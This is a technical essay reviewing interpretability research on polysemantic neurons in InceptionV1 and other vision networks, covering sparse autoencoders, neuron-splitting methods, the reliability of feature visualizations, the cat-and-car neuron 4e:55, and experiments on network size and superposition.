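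Gorton's autoencoders for InceptionV1 had two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons in the layers. Most positions in a photograph, such as those in a plain background, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5×5 windows, which contains the curve detectors.

Gorton then tested the network on drawn curves, as Olah's team had done. Some of the learned directions closely matched known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that had no dedicated neuron. Gorton's plots show that these new directions fill several gaps in the neurons' coverage, although Olah and colleagues had described the neurons as together covering the full circle.

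This is the most convincing result for directions in InceptionV1, because researchers already knew how a curve detector should behave. However, if neurons for curves at 30 and 60 degrees both respond weakly at 45 degrees, their joint activity already identifies that angle without a dedicated neuron, and the autoencoder may simply list the combination as a separate feature. Tracing whether later layers use the new directions would help show whether they matter to the network, but Gorton didn't do this.

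The autoencoders also split mixed neurons, including conv2d1:44 and the neuron for curves at two angles. But these neurons are in early layers, where Olah's team already understood most neurons. Cammarata recalls that the last layer, mixed5b, was much harder to understand. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), autoencoders have found interpretable features behind polysemantic neurons there too.

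That study used k-sparse autoencoders for the later layers because ordinary autoencoders learn many "dead" directions, which rarely or never activate. In one autoencoder with 34 million directions, only about 12 million were alive. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty.

### Directions from groups of similar images

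Researchers can also find directions by starting from a single neuron. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most strongly activated a neuron near the end of InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1. They averaged each of the layer's 2,048 channels over the image, grouped photographs with similar averages, and removed outliers. They used the mean of each group as a direction.

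Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports. Its optimized image was unreadable, but the image for one direction showed round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the image for the other showed large green areas like playing fields. Three more photographs contained a net-like pattern, but the researchers dropped this group because it had fewer than five members. The two directions may therefore not cover everything that excites the neuron.

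The number of directions also depends on a threshold for merging groups. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, including scuba divers. At one threshold the divers formed their own group, but at a higher one they merged with the other scenes. Nguyen and colleagues had also faced the choice of whether to separate or merge groups, for a neuron in AlexNet that responded to turtles and divers.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the directions from the first eight neurons on eight people, three of them experts. The participants saw images from one direction and an intruder from another, and they always found the intruder. They agreed with the suggested labels 97 percent of the time. This shows that the image groups make sense to people. But the questions covered only directions, so we can't tell from this test how much harder the original neurons would have been to label.

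The researchers also report that the photographs in a group lie much closer to the group's direction than to the neuron's axis. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a photograph that activates 100 channels equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with any one of their axes, whatever the channels respond to. Its similarity to the mean of a group of similar photographs will nearly always be higher.

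In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared all 256 neurons in an early layer of ResNet-50 with 256 directions in the same layer. The network was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. To find the directions, they sorted the layer's activations into 256 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. For every neuron and direction, they took the five images with the highest values and calculated the average similarity between them.

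The directions scored higher than the neurons. They averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale where values closer to zero mean more similar images. The advantage was largest when the researchers compared images by colour, and smaller when they compared them by category. They found a similar advantage for directions in recordings from macaque visual cortex.

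Klindt and colleagues tested their measure of similarity by using it to predict people's answers in an earlier experiment about which of two images would excite a neuron. It scored at most 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Because it did worse in later layers, the researchers limited their comparison to an early layer, so their results don't show whether directions are easier to label in later layers like mixed4e.

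Clustering also has a built-in advantage on this measure. It groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike. The five images closest to a cluster's direction are therefore likely to resemble each other even if no later neuron uses that direction.

The researchers also tried adding the activations of two neurons. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the clearer of the two neurons alone, but a good fraction were easier. Neurons that were already easy to interpret benefited least from pairing. A layer can therefore contain both neurons that are easy to interpret alone and neurons that are easier to interpret in combination.

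### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

An autoencoder replaces a layer's activations with an approximation, which can make the network less accurate. Three methods instead split a neuron according to which neurons in the previous layer excite it, and leave the network's output unchanged.

In *PURE*, Dreyer and colleagues grouped images with similar contributions from the previous layer and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron. They assigned each new image to the group whose average contributions were closest to its own.

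*PURE* compares its method with that of O'Mahony and colleagues, which groups images by the activations of the whole layer. For example, one ResNet neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but whole-layer activations also reflect the aeroplanes or boats in the picture, so they can separate images that excite the neuron for the same reason. The contributions that *PURE* uses leave out most of this irrelevant content. Its groups were more distinct according to CLIP, but the researchers didn't test them on people. The method doesn't change the network, so accuracy stays the same, but researchers can't directly make an optimized image for a virtual neuron.

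Hesse and colleagues built real channels, including ones for digital clocks and cauliflowers. They call a channel polysemantic if its average contributions for two categories have a cosine similarity below 0.5, a threshold they chose because it gave reasonable results. The similarity for clocks and cauliflowers was 0.47, so this example only just qualifies.

They then tested all the channels in the layer that met this definition. For images of the first category, the first new channel's activation was 114 percent of the original channel's, and the second's was −9 percent. For images of the second category, the figures were −21 and 125 percent. The new channels separate the two categories well, and the network's predictions don't change.

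In *DUNE*, Bağcı and colleagues compared their subunits with several kinds of autoencoder on the last layer of DINOv2. Each method produced eight units for every original neuron. The table shows how similar a unit's most activating images are to one another, how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over the whole test set, and how accurate the network is when it uses the new units.

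| Units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |
| *DUNE* subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |

The basic autoencoder lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points, and its directions were less coherent than the neurons. The best autoencoders lowered accuracy by one to three points, and their directions were much more coherent than the neurons. Results for "sparse autoencoders" therefore depend heavily on which kind is used. *DUNE* scored best on both measures of coherence without reducing accuracy. But when language models that can also read images judged the top examples, they ranked it second to an older method with an accuracy of 78.3 percent.

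The subunits also have drawbacks. Because *DUNE* splits each neuron separately, subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept. Many subunits are active at once, some with negative values, so describing a single image can take a long list of them.

These results don't show that the network itself separates the concepts, because the subunits add up to the original activation before the next layer receives it. If a cat subunit contributes 4 for one photograph and a car subunit contributes 4 for another, the neuron passes on 4 both times. A later layer can distinguish the cat from the car only by also using other neurons, which means using a direction. Splitting a neuron shows the different ways of exciting it, but the claim about directions is about the output of the whole layer.

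### Directions in networks that have learned nothing

If coherent directions show what a network has learned, a network with random weights should have fewer of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights.

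A language model described the words that activated each direction. To score the direction, a model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated it. In the larger models, directions from the trained and random versions scored about the same, but in the smaller models, those from the random versions scored lower. When the researchers replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

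A word can produce a recognizable direction even in a network that hasn't been trained. A random network turns "Tuesday" into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for it, and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict its activation well. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with a random network.

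Klindt and colleagues found that their directions were easier to interpret than neurons even in an untrained image network. Such a network can give similar activations to two photographs of green lawns, and clustering will group them. At least part of the advantage they measured may therefore come from the photographs and the method rather than from anything the network learned.

Some learned directions can still be meaningful. Gorton's curve directions respond to particular angles, and random weights are less likely to produce that response than a response to green lawns. But Gorton didn't report results for an untrained copy of InceptionV1, so it isn't clear how many of the other directions depend on training. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The main problem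 is treating a high coherence score as proof that the network learned the feature.

### When learned directions are too broad

Cammarata objects that a sparse autoencoder is a second model, so studying its directions means studying an approximation of the network instead of the network itself. If the directions are also several times broader than the neurons, as Leiphone reported from Cammarata's experiments, they are harder to label than the neurons.

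This can happen when an autoencoder has too few directions. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that autoencoders can mix features that tend to occur together, and that the problem is worse with fewer directions. Suppose half the dogs in the training photographs wear collars, and the autoencoder has a direction for dogs but none for collars. If the dog direction includes no collar, the squared error is 1 for dogs with collars and 0 for the others, an average of 0.5. If it includes half a collar, the error is 0.25 for every dog. Training therefore favours the mixed direction, even if the network represents dogs and collars separately.

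Using more directions could help, unless the directions keep changing as more are added. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. Many of the directions in the small autoencoders appeared in all the larger ones. Peng and colleagues argue that small autoencoders find the most common features and larger ones add rarer features, including narrower versions of the common ones. Although these results are for text, they suggest that comparisons between directions and neurons should use autoencoders of several sizes.

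Gorton found that some directions in the early layers of InceptionV1 were more precise than the neurons most similar to them, which is the opposite of what Cammarata reports. The two findings could both be right, since they come from different experiments and how broad a direction is depends on the layer and the autoencoder. Cammarata's objection is also mainly to autoencoders, and a network could represent features as directions even if autoencoders are bad at finding them.

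Black and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even with a perfect tool. In a network without ReLUs, doubling the activation along a direction doubles its effect on every later layer. With ReLUs, doubling it can also switch later neurons on or off. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, s − 3), where s is the strength of a direction. The neuron outputs 0 at s = 2 and 1 at s = 4, so only the stronger activation affects later layers through this neuron. A label for a direction may therefore hold only within a certain range of strengths.

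## What the images that excite neuron 4e:55 have in common

Olah and colleagues ruled out a shared feature because the images optimized to excite 4e:55 contained whiskers, fur and shiny metal. Cammarata attributes those details to the optimization and finds a V shape in both cats and cars. Both readings rely partly on synthetic images, so it matters how much such images can tell us about a neuron's response to photographs. Researchers have measured this several times, mostly on InceptionV1.

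### Predicting a neuron's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can use such images to predict which photographs excite a neuron. In the main experiment, participants saw reference images that excited a neuron in InceptionV1 strongly and others that excited it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the neuron's activation range and one from the bottom, would also excite it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or images optimized with the 2017 method.

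The ten participants in this experiment chose correctly 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, replicated the findings, and experts did no better than lay participants. With a single reference image, scores fell to 65 percent for optimized images and 73 percent for photographs. Showing the least exciting images alongside the most exciting ones tended to help, which supports Cammarata's decision to examine both poles of 4e:55.

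The advantage of photographs isn't evidence for either label for 4e:55. Asked whether a photograph of a cat or one of a bowl of soup excites the neuron more, someone who thinks it detects cats and cars and someone who thinks it detects V shapes would both choose the cat. Photographs can also help people answer correctly for the wrong reason. Clocks are common among the photographs that most excite curve detector 3b:379, so a participant who took it for a clock detector would often choose correctly.

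*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph causes a neuron's response. The researchers made two copies of each photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the neuron more. The test was taken by 323 people recruited online and by two of the researchers, who served as experts.

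| Reference images | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | 68 |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66–67 |
| None | 60 |

People can beat chance without any reference images, perhaps because covering the main object usually matters more than covering the sky. Optimized images closed only a fifth of the gap between 60 and 100 percent accuracy. They also helped no more than photographs, although their supposed advantage is that they isolate causes.

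The scores are averages over many neurons and don't include 4e:55. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from the Inception branches with 3×3 windows and with pooling, but channel 55 of mixed4e is in the branch with 1×1 windows. The squares they used to cover parts of images would also be too coarse to settle this dispute, since a square over a cat's whiskers would often hide part of its outline too.

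### When optimized images mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a network's optimized images can be unrelated to its normal behaviour. They added to InceptionV1 a small circuit with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimized images. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather neuron when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut neuron when it is an optimized image. The resulting neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image to activate it produces a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

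Their second method doesn't need a classifier. Optimized images usually excite a neuron far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added a term that is zero for photographs and becomes large only when activation exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 neurons then gave nearly the same optimized image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These constructions prove only that optimized images can mislead, since nobody tampered with 4e:55. So Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimized an image for each output category and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs from the same category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 means as similar as two from different categories. For example, suppose the activations for two cat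 photographs have a correlation of 0.5, those for a cat photograph and a pizza photograph 0.3, and those for a cat photograph and the optimized cat image 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1.

The real scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose in the last third. In the earlier layers, an image optimized for a kind of cat produced activations that were hardly more similar to those for photographs of cats than to those for photographs of pizza. The researchers tested only the output neurons, because their correct labels are known, so images for a neuron inside the network, such as 4e:55, might score higher or lower.

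The whiskers in the optimized images raised the activation of 4e:55. But if an optimized image excites the neuron through different earlier neurons than a photograph does, whiskers may matter much less in a photograph. This possibility weakens Olah and colleagues' argument against a shared feature, because they used details in the optimized images to infer what the neuron responds to.

This doubt helps Cammarata's reading but could also apply to it. Leiphone reports that the new images of 4e:55 come from an optimization that stays close to the activations of real images. That should make them more similar to photographs in this check, but neither Leiphone nor DeepTech reports that anyone ran it. The flames, foxes and jets of water are better evidence for the V shape if they come from photographs, because photographs don't depend on optimization.

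Looking at the images with the lowest values as well as the highest doesn't remove the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing both sets of images, and their values, doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any other image. For nearly any neuron, there could be another with the same two extremes and very different responses in between. Suppose two neurons both reach 10 for the same pointed, whiskered cat face and −6 for the same ball, but one responds to the pointed outline and the other to the whiskers. A V shape without whiskers might produce 9 in the first and 0 in the second.

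The proof covers the worst case, and trained neurons may be more predictable. Still, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

### A test that varies outline and details separately

*Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) argues for using controlled interventions to test hypotheses formed from observation. For 4e:55, that means changing the outline of a cat or car while keeping its details, and changing the details while keeping the outline. The table lists the predictions of each account. The account based on directions makes no prediction for a single neuron, so its column refers to a direction for cats in the whole layer.

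| Image | Unrelated features share 4e:55 | 4e:55 detects V shapes | Direction for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face with a V outline | Strong | Strong | High |
| Cat face with a rounded outline | Strong | Weak | High |
| Car front with a V outline | Strong | Strong | Low |
| Car front without the V | Strong | Weak | Low |
| Bare V | None | Strong | Low |
| Ball or ring | None | None; sum well below zero | Low |

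The second, fourth and fifth rows distinguish between sharing and a V detector, but the dispute has mostly relied on images like those in the first and third rows, which don't. The results in the last column are compatible with either reading of the neuron, because a layer can contain a direction for cats regardless of what channel 55 detects.

Rounding off a cat's head also makes it look less like a cat, so the activation might fall for that reason alone. A comparison edit, such as moving the eyes apart, would show how strongly the neuron responds to a distorted cat whose V is intact. It would be easier to compare existing photographs. ImageNet has separate categories for Siamese cats, which have wedge-shaped heads, and Persian cats, which have round, flat faces. If 4e:55 detects Vs, Siamese cats should excite it much more than Persian cats.

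The V might also account for only part of the response. A bare V and a round-headed cat would then each excite the neuron, but less than a pointed cat would. This result would support a weaker version of Cammarata's claim.

A strong response to cat faces with only a weak response to bare Vs would be ambiguous. If the pointed cat produces 8 and the bare V produces 1, there are at least three explanations:

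- The neuron detects cats, and the V hardly matters. A round-headed cat should then produce nearly 8.
- The neuron needs a V together with animal or car details. A round-headed cat should then produce much less than 8.
- Two lines on a blank background are too unlike a photograph to excite a neuron this deep in the network. Vs with realistic texture, such as flames or folded cloth, should then excite it more than the drawing does.

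Drawn curves strongly excited the curve detectors, but those neurons are five modules earlier, where simple lines are a more natural stimulus. *Curve detectors* reports that edges and angles also excite them weakly because of how they detect curves. A weak response to a bare V in 4e:55 could likewise be a side effect of detecting something else.

A strong response to rounded cats and cars wouldn't prove that the two are unrelated, because they may share a feature other than a V shape. Both often face the camera, look symmetrical and have two bright spots side by side. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team found in another InceptionV1 case that supposed dog neurons receiving a car signal detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. So the test should also include cats and cars seen from the side, and some with one eye or headlight covered.

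The rounded controls need careful interpretation because the ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises the question of why it is then useful to know that an image produces a large negative value. Adding a ring to a pointed cat face would help answer this for 4e:55. If the ring lowers the activation from 8 to 3, while a square of the same size lowers it only to 7, roundness inhibits the neuron and lowers its output.

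The weights could provide a further check. Because 4e:55 uses 1×1 windows, it computes one weighted sum of the previous layer's 528 channels at a single position. It can't detect whether two lines in different places meet, so any V must already be present in those channels. If its largest weights come from detectors of many kinds of pointed shapes, that would support the V explanation. Separate groups of cat and car detectors would suggest a mixture, although those detectors' labels would need the same scrutiny. DeepTech reports that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections, but doesn't give the weights.

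Nobody appears to have published the full test for 4e:55. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explains the test's logic with a different feature, sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. The article says researchers ran experiments like this on similar neurons and found that the neurons responded only to cats and cars, but it doesn't name the experiments. For 4e:55, that claim is hard to reconcile with the foxes in the 2017 images or with the flames and jets that Cammarata found.

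The closest completed test concerns language models. DeepTech reports that Cammarata's team had AI agents write new texts from descriptions of 200 random neurons. Some texts were meant to excite the neuron, and others were near misses that narrowly failed to fit the description. Among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76 percent of the texts meant to excite a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the near misses. ASuitable text that fails to excite the neuron suggests that the description is too broad, while a near miss that excites it suggests that the description is too narrow. But because near misses stay close to the description, they would seldom reveal a second, unrelated response. DeepTech also notes that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a description covers everything a neuron does.

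### Why "unrelated" depends on the vocabulary

A cat, a fox, a car and a fireboat's jet are different kinds of object, but all four may have a pointed shape. A Persian cat is rounder, so grouping by shape would put it with a ball. ImageNet encourages people to group images by object instead, because its photographs come with category names that mostly refer to objects. Someone who goes through the categories that excite a neuron will therefore tend to find more mixtures than someone who compares outlines. Dreyer and colleagues faced the same problem with the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, which seemed to detect triangles.

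Sometimes the images that excite a neuron share a feature that doesn't have a name yet. The essay that made 4e:55 famous describes a family of neurons that confused Olah and colleagues until they found a better description and named them high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to fine patterns on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other. This contrast helps the network find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Photographs that share it could show almost any object, so a list of their categories would look arbitrary.

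Shape words don't always work better than object names. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* reports that CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, learned visual patterns specific to countries, from landmarks to sporting events. A tower and a football match have little in common as shapes, but a country's name can connect them. InceptionV1 wasn't trained on captions, so such a connection is less plausible there.

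Any two photographs have something in common. Cats and cars, for example, both appear on streets, and both can be black. A shared feature explains a neuron's responses only if it also predicts new ones. The label "cat or car front" fits the original evidence but gives no reason to expect a response to flames. "V shape" predicts that response, and also that a Persian cat will excite the neuron much less than a Siamese. If the two cats excite it equally, "V shape" is the wrong label, even though it fits the flames.

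## Whether a shortage of neurons produces arbitrary mixtures

Even if neuron 4e:55 turns out to detect V shapes, other neurons in InceptionV1 may still mix unrelated things because the network has too few neurons to represent each one separately. The images that excite a neuron don't show why it responds to several things. Evidence on the cause comes from one circuit that researchers traced through the weights, from versions of InceptionV1 trained with more or fewer neurons, and from comparisons between networks of different sizes.

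### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

The car neuron in mixed4c responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that its signal spreads in the next layer, mixed4d, over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. It doesn't feed another pure car detector there.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had already isolated cars in one neuron before combining them with dogs. Mixed neurons would be hard to avoid if the network detected cars and dogs through the same tangled steps. The researchers interpreted the later mixing as a way to save neurons.

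However, pure neurons often feed other detectors. Wheel detectors feed car detectors, for example, and the result isn't considered a mixture. The argument for superposition therefore depends on the car detector feeding neurons that otherwise have nothing to do with cars.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now rejects that reading. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut connections in it. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides, which is true of both a car seen from the front and a dog looking into the lens.

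The article attributes the old label to the training photographs, which show far more dogs than cars. A search for the image that most excites the neurons therefore ends up at dogs. Real photographs could mislead in the same way, since about a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dogs and people often photograph dogs face-on. Researchers could correct for this by comparing proportions. If dogs make up 40 percent of the front-facing, symmetrical objects in ImageNet and the neurons have no preference for them, dogs should make up about 40 percent of such objects that strongly excite the neurons. A share of 95 percent would mean that the neurons favour dogs.

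The wiring also poses a problem for the new label. Windows above wheels are at least as visible from the side of a car as from the front, so if the mixed4c neuron excites the front-view neurons, a car in profile should excite them too. The new label therefore requires that the front-view neurons also have negative weights from side-view features, or an activation threshold high enough that they fire only when other features, such as headlights, are present.

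### Whether later neurons recover the car

Superposition also requires something to read the stored feature, as a later neuron did in the example with two dogs and a car. Cammarata reports that in the real circuit "nothing reads that combination", and calls the circuit's behavior ordinary generalization and composition.

In Leiphone's account, the car signal picks up the information that the object faces forward, continues into deeper layers, and divides between circuits for cars and circuits for dogs, so later neurons evidently do use the output of these neurons. This is still compatible with the account above if later neurons get from them only the information that something faces the camera, and get the information that it is a car from other neurons.

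InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass a layer, so all the information about cars that reaches mixed4e passes through the 528 channels of mixed4d. If none of those channels detects cars by itself, later layers must combine several channels to detect cars, whichever reading is correct. The readings differ on what each channel represents. If the channels represent "faces the camera", "shiny metal" and "wheel", a car front is an ordinary combination of features, like a red square in Olah's example of coloured shapes. If they represent several kinds of dog, the network has stored the car in superposition.

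Several measurements would distinguish the two readings:

| Test | If cars and dogs share the neurons to save room | If the neurons detect front views |
|---|---|---|
| Show cars from the side | The neurons respond | They barely respond |
| Show owls and masks face-on | They don't respond | They respond |
| Set the weights from the car neuron to these neurons to zero | Later layers recognize cars less well from any angle | They mainly have trouble with cars seen from the front |
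| Swap activations among these neurons, keeping the total the same | Later neurons lose the car | Later neurons change little |

The last test works because superposition stores the car in a particular pattern of activations. Suppose a car gives three of the neurons activations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0, and the researcher changes these to 0, 0.8 and 0.8. A later neuron tuned to the original pattern no longer detects it, but one that gives all three similar weights, as evidence of a front view, still receives a total of 1.6.

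Cutting the weights could also have almost no effect, if enough evidence of cars reaches later layers through other channels. The circuit would then be unimportant for recognizing cars and a poor example of storage. Olah and colleagues proposed testing an explanation of a circuit by predicting the effects of editing its weights. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team cut connections, but not how much the network's output changed.

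Splitting the neurons by their inputs, as Dreyer and colleagues did in ResNet-50, would be less informative here, because a front-view detector could also receive its input from separate car and dog neurons.

Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no second published example. There is therefore much less evidence from the weights for superposition in InceptionV1 than its fame suggests. But reinterpreting one circuit doesn't show that the rest of the network has no superposition.

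### The same number of neurons in a better design

If a shortage of neurons caused the confusing responses in InceptionV1's last layer, those responses should persist in a network of the same size trained on the same photographs. Cammarata tested this by adding architectural changes developed since 2014 to help deep layers learn. In the resulting network, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are "easily interpretable", whereas researchers had found almost no such neurons in the original's last layer. Cammarata describes the new network as broadly legible throughout.

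This is good evidence that the design of the original network caused much of the confusion. But a shortage of neurons was never a very likely cause in the last layer, because its 1,024 neurons are enough for each of the 1,000 categories to have its own. A clean last layer is therefore weak evidence about the middle layers, where a network might benefit from many more features than it has neurons. The legibility of those middle layers matters more to the dispute over superposition than the 99 percent figure does.

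"Easily interpretable" is a researcher's judgement, not a test score. Leiphone connects the figure to the newer optimized images from Cammarata's team. Like Cammarata's percentages for language models, the figure probably depends on what counts as "one thing". The modernized network is online, so others can examine its neurons. A more reliable comparison would have people label a mix of neurons from the old and new networks without knowing which network each came from.

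The tools changed along with the architecture, which makes it harder to say how much each contributed. Leiphone reports that many more neurons in the original network become readable with the newer tools. But Cammarata finds that the original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Both the tools and the architecture seem to matter, and examining the modernized network with the 2017 tools would help separate their effects.

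### More neurons, and far fewer

Cammarata also trained the modernized network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The number of weights in a convolution is proportional to its input channels times its output channels. If "size" means the number of weights, and the networks differ only in width, the largest network has about 17 times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, since 17 × 17 = 289.

The networks were broadly interpretable at every size. In a small network, a single car neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, several neurons each respond to some of those kinds. Cammarata concludes that a shortage of neurons makes them less specific but not arbitrary.

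In the most extreme experiment, according to Leiphone, Cammarata cut a single layer, mixed3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections at this point to carry the input around the layer, so all information about the image had to pass through those 10 neurons. Each of them was interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten curve detectors for different angles, and two detected various kinds of circle.

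This result counts against the idea that any severe shortage of neurons leads a network to combine unrelated things. But superposition works best with rare features and many neurons, so mixed3b is an unfavourable place to look for it. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 in a layer of 480 neurons and about 0.32 in a layer of 10, so features packed into the smaller layer would interfere much more.

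A small layer can still use superposition if its features are rare enough, but curves are fairly common. Curve detector 3b:379 activates in about 11 percent of cases. Elhage and colleagues trained an absolute-value network in which inputs about that common produced only a few slightly mixed neurons, so their theory doesn't clearly predict arbitrary mixtures in the squeezed layer. Cutting mixed4e from 832 neurons to 100 would be a harder test for Cammarata, because features such as car fronts and floppy ears are rarer than curves.

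If the squeezed network's accuracy fell sharply, it may have lost most features instead of representing them with fewer neurons.

The labels are also a problem. In Gorton's results, a neuron for curves at two angles in the original mixed3b looked polysemantic, yet a neuron that responds to curves at ten angles in the squeezed network counts as interpretable under the label "curves and rings". The broader label is reasonable, but researchers need to apply the same standard to both networks. Otherwise, the squeezed layer may look cleaner only because its neurons have vaguer labels.

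### Nine networks and 1,900 people

If networks mix features because they lack neurons, larger networks should be easier to interpret, since more features can have a neuron of their own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image classifiers. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The others included wider and deeper networks, two trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's 1 million or so, and one trained to resist deliberately misleading images.

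For each network, the researchers chose 84 neurons by picking a layer at random and then a neuron within it. As in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, participants saw nine images that strongly excited the neuron and nine of those that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. About 30 people judged each neuron, and at least 63 took part for each network. The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people and collected over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

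With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet. Optimized images helped people less than photographs did in every network, and they tended to help less in more accurate networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. They used photographs with slightly less extreme activations, beginning at the 99th percentile, instead of the most extreme ones. Scores dropped sharply, and with optimized images they fell almost to chance. The participants had learned to recognize the strongest stimuli but understood much less about how the neurons usually behave.

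### How both results could hold

In both sets of experiments, size alone made little difference. Cammarata found networks legible at every size, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger ones. Neither result suggests that mixtures disappear as neurons become plentiful. That doesn't refute superposition, because a larger network may use its extra neurons to represent more features and remain just as crowded.

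The evidence on newer designs conflicts. Leiphone reports that more than 99 percent of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer are clearly readable, and that Cammarata considers better-performing models easier to interpret. In the human experiment, ConvNeXt was among the least interpretable networks, and interpretability did not rise with accuracy across networks that ranged from about 60 to 85 percent accurate.

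Part of the conflict may come from the choice of layers. The 99 percent figure is for ConvNeXt's last layer, while the human experiment drew neurons from many layers. Better optimized images can explain only some of the remaining difference, because the human scores were also about 80 percent with photographs, which don't depend on optimization.

The bigger difference is that the human test measures whether people can predict strong responses from examples, while Cammarata's figure describes whether a researcher can find a sensible explanation of the neuron. A neuron that mixes cats and cars can therefore get a perfect score on the human test, and a neuron that responds to a single subtle feature, such as left-right symmetry, can get a poor score if participants don't notice it.

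The scores for different layers support this explanation. People who had studied InceptionV1 closely found its last layer by far the most confusing, yet Zimmermann and colleagues found a strong relation between depth and score only in the two networks trained on captioned images. Their test apparently missed the difference that specialists had seen. It may also have included too few neurons, since 84 neurons across nine modules is about nine per module.

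Running the human test on Cammarata's modernized network would allow a direct comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Testing only a last layer of 1,024 neurons, at 30 answers per neuron, would take about 31,000 answers and cost around $4,000. A later paper from the same research group, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, aims to eliminate the human labour.

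The task would have to change to reveal mixtures. Suppose the reference images for 4e:55 showed only cats, and the new photographs were a car front and a ball. Participants who noticed the pointed shape would choose the car, while those who thought the neuron detected cats would have to guess. If people could often predict one kind of stimulus from another, that would be good evidence that the stimuli are related.

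### Limited capacity and chance

When a layer has too few neurons, features share dimensions only under certain conditions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) explains these conditions in terms of capacity. Each feature receives some capacity, from 0 if the network ignores it to 1 if it has a dimension to itself, and the total can't exceed the layer's number of dimensions. The best allocation puts each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most, so features share only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

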